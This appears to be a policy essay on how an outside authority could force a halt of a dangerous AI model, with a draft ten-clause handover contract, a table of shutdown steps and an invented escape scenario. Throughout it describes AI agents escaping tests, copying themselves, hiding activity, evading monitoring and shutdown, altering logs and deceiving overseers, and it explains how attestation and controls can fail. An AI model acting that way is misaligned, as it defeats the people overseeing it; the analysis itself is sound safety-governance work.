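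Cloud companies could report how many machines a developer rents, but they do not normally see what those machines do. Some have also invested in the developers they would report on. Investors can still provide useful reports, as when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards.

Attestation could in principle show that none of the chips at a site had loaded the training software. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already support a form of it, which lets customers check that a cloud company cannot read their data. An authority would need protection against tampering by the chips' owner, who can open the machines. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000 could forge some attestations. Inspectors or seals would therefore have to protect the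 machines.

Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips could also be designed to work only while they received a message from the authorities every minute. The authorities could then stop the chips by ending the messages, and would need less evidence from the developer. This is only an idea, and the chips already in use lack the feature. An attacker who blocked the messages could also shut down every service that depended on those chips.

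### Copies elsewhere

The authority can never search every computer, so it can't fully prove that no other copy of the model exists. Running copies are also harder to watch for than training runs. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are more numerous, smaller and less visible.

Research on how to check compliance is at an early stage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for building the ability to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They list about 400 research questions, including which computers governments would need to monitor after a halt and how to monitor even the known ones.

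An authority can still make a hidden copy less likely. A frontier model's weights are large, so anyone measuring the data leaving the developer's network would see a fast transfer. Since May 2025, Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. These measures work less well against a thief who takes the weights slowly, and they do nothing about a copy taken before the measures were in place.

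After a stop, the authority could require the developer to list every known copy, explain how it searched for others and say what it could not check. The first list might well be incomplete, as OpenAI's first search was after the Hugging Face break-in. Nuclear inspectors can similarly measure the material that a government declares, but they need much wider access before they will conclude that it has declared everything.

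### Six steps from monitoring to cutting the power

If the developer cannot show that the model has stopped, officials may have to turn to other companies. Colgan and colleagues arrange the options in six steps, with the most disruptive last.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | The developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
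| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud company | The system has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines that the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
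| 5. Force other companies to disconnect it from the internet | Network companies and the data centre's landlord | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is enough to keep the system online, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues think officials might need the last step if the developer is unwilling or unable to act, if the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or if people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all of these problems by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so officials should not assume that several safeguards are unlikely to fail at once.

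The first three steps depend heavily on information from the developer's systems, which the model may have altered. A shutdown of the whole facility is easier to check, because an inspector can see that the machines have no power. But it affects every other customer in the building and can erase temporary records of what the model did. If there is time, the engineers should save those records first.

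Cutting grid power may achieve little at first because data centres have backup power, and some will barely need the grid. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) describes a campus in Utah where Caterpillar is installing four gigawatts of gas generators, more than Austin needs. An order to the local utility might have little effect on such a site, so officials would have to stop the generators or their fuel supply.

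The law adds delay. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site. The people who wrote those rules did not expect that activity inside one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. By the time a court ordered a disconnection, the system could have copied itself elsewhere.

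Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system that is running on known machines and that the developer can't stop. In a much worse emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. If the system could move to other computers faster than officials could find it and order a power cut, the cut probably wouldn't work.

Vermeer is more optimistic about stopping a system at a single site, where he says "you literally unplug a cable". Both views can be right, because a technician inside the building can disconnect a machine in minutes, while an official outside may need days to get anyone to do it. An authority would therefore gain more from a data-centre operator's advance promise to shut down on request, including its generators, than from a new power over the electricity grid.

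### Protecting trade secrets and model weights

Developers can reasonably object that inspection creates a security risk. Each additional person with access to the weights could steal them or become a target for spies. Training records could also reveal methods that a rival would pay a lot to learn.

The risk of an inspection depends on what the inspectors need to see. To check compliance with a stop order, they mainly need to know which machines are running and what software is on them. They don't need to know how the model works or take the weights away. Safety testing before a release requires much closer access to the model.

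TikTok's draft agreement limited exposure of its source code by having Oracle inspect it in dedicated centres. The technical committee that monitored Microsoft's antitrust settlement similarly worked on the company's premises. An AI developer could provide a secure room where inspectors read logs on the company's equipment and take away only their own approved notes.

Inspectors could also look for copies of the weights without opening them, by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. The developer would supply hashes of its weights, and inspectors would compare them with the hashes of files on a suspect machine. Nobody can practically reconstruct the weights from a hash. But even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash, so this method finds only exact copies.

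A more ambitious design would let a sealed computer examine the confidential records and give inspectors only an answer, such as whether a forbidden model had run that day. Nuclear experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work on a similar device in the 1990s. It would measure a sensitive weapon component and show a green or red light, without revealing the measurements. They built prototypes, but none has entered regular use under a treaty. Each side must be sure the other has not rigged the device, and the same difficulty would arise with AI.

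The law can protect what inspectors learn. The draft TikTok agreement gave information from the parties the same confidentiality as other CFIUS business, which exempted it from public-records requests. ByteDance and TikTok would have published an agreed summary of the terms within a week of the agreement taking effect. A law on AI inspections could add criminal penalties for leaks and temporarily bar inspectors from joining a competitor.

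Too much secrecy would make the authority itself hard to check. In the TikTok case, the government blacked out classified parts of Newman's declaration, so Simkins had to answer an argument he could not fully read. A developer accused of breaking a stop order could be in the same position. It should at least be able to have a lawyer and a technical expert, both with security clearance, examine all the evidence. The authority could also keep the evidence secret but tell the public which of the four things it had confirmed.

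## A draft commitment, clause by clause

A developer could write a handover commitment in ten clauses, most of them borrowed from banks, health agencies, airlines and TikTok. In the draft below, the developer promises to stop a model within an hour of certain events. An independent panel, acting as the outside authority, decides whether the stop continues. The developer regains control after three days unless the panel gives written reasons for a longer stop.

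The draft is an illustration. No developer has adopted it, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

### The cases compared

| Case | What triggers it? | Who decides? | What does the company cede? | How does anyone check? | How does control return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order to Anthropic | An official's judgement | The Commerce Secretary | Access by foreigners, and in practice all external deployment | Customers could see that the models were gone, but nobody could see internal use | Negotiation, after 18 days |
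| Bank receivership | Very low capital, or another ground such as a lack of cash | Usually one regulator closes the bank and the FDIC takes over | The whole bank | The FDIC runs the bank itself | It rarely does, because the FDIC sells the bank or winds it down |
| US public health emergency | The health secretary's judgement | The health secretary | Very little | The secretary reports spending to Congress | It lapses after 90 days unless renewed |
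| Food recall | A reasonable probability of serious harm | The FDA | The right to sell the food | Officials look for the food in shops | The FDA cancels the order or the company completes the recall |
| Civil Reserve Air Fleet | Too few volunteers for a military need | A military commander, with the defence secretary's approval | The use of aircraft and crews | Inspections beforehand, then the flights themselves | The military ends the activation |
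| TikTok's draft agreement (never in force) | Any of twelve listed events | TikTok had to stop, or the government could tell Oracle to do it | Operation of the US service | Oracle and other auditors | The government's written consent |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Any of four kinds of incident | The Homeland Security Secretary | Inference and access | Audits and inspections | The bill does not say |

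TikTok's draft had the clearest triggers. Bank law has the best division of labour, since one body usually declares the failure and another takes control. Neither is much help with returning control, so the commitment's clause on that draws on how Anthropic got its models back in stages.

### Published plans for an AI emergency

An early plan, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), considered three scenarios: a model escapes control while automating AI research, a foreign state steals a model's weights, and a publicly released model helps people make biological weapons. In the first scenario, it called for the US government to halt the model's development, secure its weights and bring experts together within 48 hours. It also recommended triggers set in advance, drills, a staffed hotline and inspectors based inside AI companies. These were proposals for the government,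 but a developer could agree to most of them by contract.

Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis, citing an amendment to phase down a group of greenhouse gases that was ready years before governments would accept it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents, such as AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases where a system works against its overseers. Accidents call for automatic circuit-breakers, while a hostile system calls for steps that somebody authorises one at a time. In the first hour nobody may know which kind of emergency it is, so the draft begins with an automatic stop and leaves later steps to the panel.

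### What the developer cedes, and when

> **Clause 1: Decisions.** During a handover, the developer will obey the panel's orders to suspend external or internal deployment of the affected model and to secure its weights. The developer will also pause training of that model and its derivatives for the first 72 hours, and consult the panel before resuming. The panel has no other powers.

The list is exhaustive because the CDC's eviction moratorium showed how far an agency can stretch a general power. The draft treats training more gently after 72 hours because developers' argument that they will fall behind their rivals is strongest when a pause is long. A stricter draft would leave training under the panel's control throughout.

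The contract would have to define "suspend" carefully. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent, from the model to the power supply, and explains that stopping the model does not cancel instructions it has already sent. Suspension should therefore include ending the agents' programs, cancelling their credentials and closing the channels they use to communicate. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI wiped a message board its agents had built, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

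> Clause 2, triggers. A handover starts in any of the three ways in this table.

| Trigger | Draft wording | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Listed event | Somebody has reasonable grounds to believe that a model entered a computer system without its owner's consent and without a person directing it to, that a copy of the weights left the developer's control, that a model evaded monitoring or a shutdown, or that the developer withheld records from the panel | The developer stops the model within an hour, without waiting for approval |
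| Evidence threshold | Testers bypass the safeguards on a dangerous capability in more than 5% of attempts in an agreed test, or two smaller incidents with the same cause occur within 30 days | The developer tells the panel within 24 hours, and the panel may order a stop or a narrower restriction |
| Panel's judgement | Four of the five panel members find in writing that a model poses a serious and imminent risk of irreversible harm | The panel may order a stop |

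The listed events follow TikTok's draft and WHO's rule that a single case of smallpox requires a report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested escalation rules of this kind on ten AI incidents. They criticise California's Senate Bill 53 for counting the theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may detect the theft but never learn what the thief did with the weights.

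The evidence threshold resembles the capital categories for banks, where a weaker result first brings a milder duty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) similarly recommends requiring reports well before the point where work must stop. The rule about repeated incidents comes from EU financial regulation, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a model. This rule would probably have covered OpenAI's two early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

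The panel's judgement, which follows the Silicon Valley Bank and Ebola cases, is for dangers that nobody listed.

### Who can start a handover

> **Clause 3, invocation.** The developer's on-call engineers, its chief executive and the panel's duty officer may each declare a listed event. A government testing centre may send the panel a written finding. Anyone may report an attack to the duty officer, who will reply within an hour and send the technical traces to every developer that has signed. Each developer will search its records within two hours.

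The search duty addresses the main problem in the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim could not tell whose model had attacked it. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a possible government-run AI project, wanted both technical staff and leaders to be able to call a pause. She also describes a US system for urgent intelligence warnings that, in its first year, cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

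This clause gives no role to agencies that buy the developer's services, a lesson from the airline fleet and the Pentagon dispute. The developer also has to verify each order, for example by calling back on a number it already has. Perez warns that an attacker could take over a system that obeys anyone who asks convincingly.

> **Clause 4 (silence).** If the panel has not answered a report about an evidence threshold within 24 hours, the developer will stop the affected model until the panel answers, for up to 72 hours.

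This default comes from Title II, under which a takeover goes ahead if the court does not rule in time. The 72-hour cap protects the developer if the panel has stopped functioning. A stop for a listed event does not wait for an answer.

### What happens during a stop

> **Clause 5 (duration).** A stop ends after 72 hours unless the panel extends it. The panel may extend it for up to 14 days at a time and must give written reasons based on current evidence. A duty officer who declared the event may not vote on an extension. After 30 days, only an independent arbitrator may extend the stop. A new stop on the same facts counts as an extension.

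The written reasons come from bank law. The last sentence closes the gap that let the CDC replace its lapsed eviction moratorium.

> **Clause 6 (preservation).** Before it shuts down any machine, the developer will, as far as the one-hour deadline allows, save the weights, logs and agents' messages in storage that its staff and models cannot alter.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar requirement, and Perez found no other American proposal that does. The weights stay sealed on the developer's premises because the panel doesn't need a copy.

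> **Clause 7. Essential users.** Hospitals, emergency services, utilities and payment systems may register for a fallback. During a stop, the developer will provide registered users with an earlier model that does not share the fault, or help them work without AI.

This is equivalent to a bridge bank. Perez suggests that such users should have to maintain a minimum capacity set by sector regulators, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. The developer should agree these minimums with each user in advance, because a hospital cannot design a fallback in an hour.

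### Appeal, return and rehearsal

> Clause 8, appeal. The developer may appeal to the arbitrator, who will rule within 24 hours on whether the trigger occurred and whether the stop is wider than necessary. The stop continues in the meantime.

The deadline comes from Title II, and the FDA similarly stops a food's distribution before hearing the company's case. The arbitrator can also narrow an order, and a narrower order might have spared most of Anthropic's customers in June.

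> **Clause 9 (Return).** The panel will end the stop once the developer has explained the cause, listed every known copy of the model, described how it searched for others, and fixed the fault, and once an outside tester has confirmed the fix. The model will return to internal use first, then to selected customers, then to everyone. If a stop lapses, the developer will publish the same evidence before restarting the model.

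Gruetzemacher argues that people must eliminate the threat before they relax containment, so the clause does not count a period without incidents as a reason to relax it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that someone who wanted restrictions to last could deliberately cause incidents. A rival might have that motive here.

> **Clause 10: Rehearsal.** Twice a year, once without warning, the developer will stop a working model in an exercise with its cloud companies, the panel and the relevant agencies. It will publish how long the stop took.

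This clause is modeled on the airline fleet's exercises but adds the government agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends using exercises to clarify who has authority to decide. Developers could supply realistic scenarios from their own hazard studies, an idea in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

Rosenbacke and colleagues call an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact", and Perez's data support this. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm that Perez studied, nothing stopped the system. In 35 of the incidents with autonomous systems, a stop was possible in principle, but people lacked the authority or the technology to stop the system. The technology was missing in 30 of the 35. Most of those systems were vehicles and robots, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI agents, but it suggests that a legal promise does little without a working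 mechanism.

### How often the trigger would be wrong

Any trigger sensitive enough to be useful will sometimes stop a harmless model. Suppose a real emergency has a 1% chance of happening in a given week, which is about 40% over a year. Suppose also that the trigger catches 95% of real emergencies and fires wrongly in 1% of other weeks. This is what would happen on average over 10,000 weeks:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
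|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergency | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No emergency | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Only 95 of the 194 alarms are real, or about 49%. False alarms are rare in any one week, but ordinary weeks are so much more common than emergencies that they produce about as many alarms. The developer would face about one alarm a year. If real emergencies were ten times rarer, only about 9% of alarms would be real.

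It would help to have the panel review every alarm. If it correctly judged 90% of the real alarms and 90% of the false ones, about 90% of the alarms it confirmed would be real, but it would wrongly dismiss nine or ten of the 95 real ones. These figures hold only if the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the trigger's, and they would be related if both relied on logs that the model had altered.

### When a stop is worth its cost

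A trigger that is wrong half the time can still be worth having. On a simple expected-cost rule, the panel should stop a model when

p × L × e > C

where p is the probability that the emergency is real, L is the loss if it runs its course, e is the share of that loss a stop would avert, and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose L is $20 billion, e is 0.5 and C is $0.5 billion. The threshold for p is then 0.5 ÷ (20 × 0.5), or 5%. An alarm with a 49% chance of being real is far above that. Stopping would save an expected $4.9 billion for a cost of $0.5 billion.

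The threshold rises with the length of the stop. If a 72-hour stop cost $50 million and averted the same share of the loss, a 0.5% chance would justify it. A stop of several months that cost $5 billion would need a 50% chance. The draft therefore allows a short stop on weak evidence and requires new reasons for each extension. C should also include the effect of false alarms on staff, who may respond more slowly after several of them.

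The rule works less well when harm is irreversible, because a developer can restart a model that was stopped needlessly, but nobody can recall stolen weights or revive the dead. The formula also omits the risk that waiting for better evidence will remove the chance to act on it. If L is large enough, as in human extinction, even a tiny probability justifies almost any stop, so the rule no longer separates good alarms from bad ones. Gomez and colleagues treat irreversibility as a separate test, asking whether people could contain the incident, regain control, restore the affected systems and repair the effects on society.

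The estimates are also unreliable. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts' AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude, and that official reviews concede that assessments based on likelihood fail for this kind of risk. If one panel member put p at 0.5% and another at 50%, then under the rule the first would leave the model running and the second would stop it. The value of e is just as uncertain. If copies had already escaped, a stop might avert only 5% of the loss. The threshold would then rise to 50%, and the rule would favour doing nothing in one of the worst situations.

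The formula is useful for exposing disagreements, but it is a poor trigger. Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments test their abilities against a wide range of scenarios instead of ranking dangers by likelihood. The panel could take a similar approach by writing down a range for each number in the formula and checking whether a stop makes sense across most of those ranges.

### An invented incident

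Suppose a developer called Alder and most of its rivals have signed the draft. One Saturday night, agents running on an unreleased Alder model escape from a test.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A payroll company notices somebody copying its customer files with a stolen password. It cancels the password and calls the duty officer. |
| Hour 1 | The duty officer calls back. Neither of them knows whether an AI is involved. The duty officer sends the network addresses to every developer that has signed. |
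| Hour 3 | An Alder engineer finds one of the addresses in the records of an internal test. Other companies use the same address, so the engineer puts the chance of a real match at one in five, and declares a listed event. |
| Hour 4 | Alder has saved the logs, stopped the model and its training, and cancelled the agents' credentials. A hospital group that was trying out the model moves to an earlier one. |
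| Hour 7 | The payroll company sees new activity. The agents had set up a program on a rented machine, where it now uses another company's model. The machine's owner has not signed anything. |
| Hour 10 | Four panel members vote to stop Alder's main product as well, because it belongs to the same model family. Alder appeals. |
| Hour 16 | The owner of the rented machine finally answers the phone and switches it off. |
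| Hour 34 | The arbitrator finds no evidence against the main product, and Alder restores it. |
| Hour 72 | The panel extends the stop on the test model by 14 days, because Alder is still searching for copies. |
| Day 11 | An outside tester confirms the fix, and Alder restarts the model for internal use only. |

Alder stops its model four hours after the victim's first call. In the real case, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days. The invented response is faster mainly because every developer searches its records and one engineer can act on a weak match. A one-in-five chance is well above the 5% threshold, and an unreleased model is less disruptive to stop than a popular product.

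The draft works less well after that. The program keeps running for nine hours on a machine whose owner has no obligation to the panel. The stop on Alder's main product is a false alarm that takes a day to correct, which harms customers.

The whole response also depends on the payroll company noticing the theft, and some of the victims in Anthropic's incidents did not notice what had happened to them. If Alder had not signed, the other developers would have searched their records and found no match.

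### Whether developers would stop looking for evidence

If evidence of danger can get a developer's best model shut down, the developer has a reason not to look for that evidence. It could run fewer tests, keep fewer logs or decide not to investigate an odd result. Perez notes that most current rules leave it to the regulated company to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company could write its list of triggers so that none ever applies.

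Anthropic's conduct is somewhat reassuring. After OpenAI's disclosure, it chose to search about 141,000 test records and found break-ins by its own models. But no automatic stop depended on what it found, so being open had less serious consequences for Anthropic than it would under the draft.

One reply is that the contract could require scheduled tests and log searches, with outsiders running some of them. It could also treat missing logs as withheld records, which are a listed event, much as bank law treats hidden books.

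The contract could also reward developers for reporting events themselves. Suppose a developer that reports an event faces a three-day stop, while one that an outsider catches faces 30 days. Counting only lost days, a developer would expect to lose fewer by hiding the event if the chance of discovery were below 10%. For a break-in at another company, victims, inspectors and protected employees could probably raise the chance above 10%. They would find it much harder to discover a worrying test result that only two engineers had seen.

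These measures should work fairly well for events that leave traces outside the developer and for tests that the contract names. But a developer could pass every scheduled test and still avoid the experiment most likely to reveal a new danger, so the panel needs the power to add tests at short notice.

### Whether the panel would know enough

The panel might lack the skill to use its powers. Wasil and colleagues worried that an official who received a warning would not know whom to tell, or that a senior official would not understand why it mattered. CyberScoop's opinion article against the AI Kill Switch Act points out that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, had not finished its security standards for AI agents. A panel with less money than CAISI would be even less prepared.

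Under the draft, the panel needs little technical skill in the first hours. A duty officer can recognise a break-in without understanding how the model works, and the developer's engineers carry out the stop. Greater expertise would not guarantee a faster answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until July.

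The panel could also borrow expertise from national AI safety institutes, which Chatham House wants to act as technical authorities in a crisis and to form rapid-response teams with their allies. The supply of outside experts may grow soon. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. It also describes three federal proposals for a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. Such a regulator could take over the panel's role if Congress created it.

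Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that all participating developers pay for this expertise through a common fund under an independent body, so that no company pays its own supervisor directly.

Developers could reasonably ask for proof that the panel is competent before they sign. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether they have an emergency plan that covers AI, have clear coordination between agencies, have run exercises recently and have experience of real incidents. The contract could apply similar tests to the panel and let it act on its own judgement only after it had completed an exercise with the developer.

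These replies are convincing for a short stop after a listed event, but much weaker for the decision to restart, when the panel has to judge whether the developer has understood and fixed the fault. That judgment may get harder as AI does more of the analysis. Perez quotes Anthropic's warning that AI systems might one day produce much of the research behind its risk assessments and be capable of obscuring evidence. The panel would then need testers who could check the fix without relying on the developer's models, and few of them work outside the companies.
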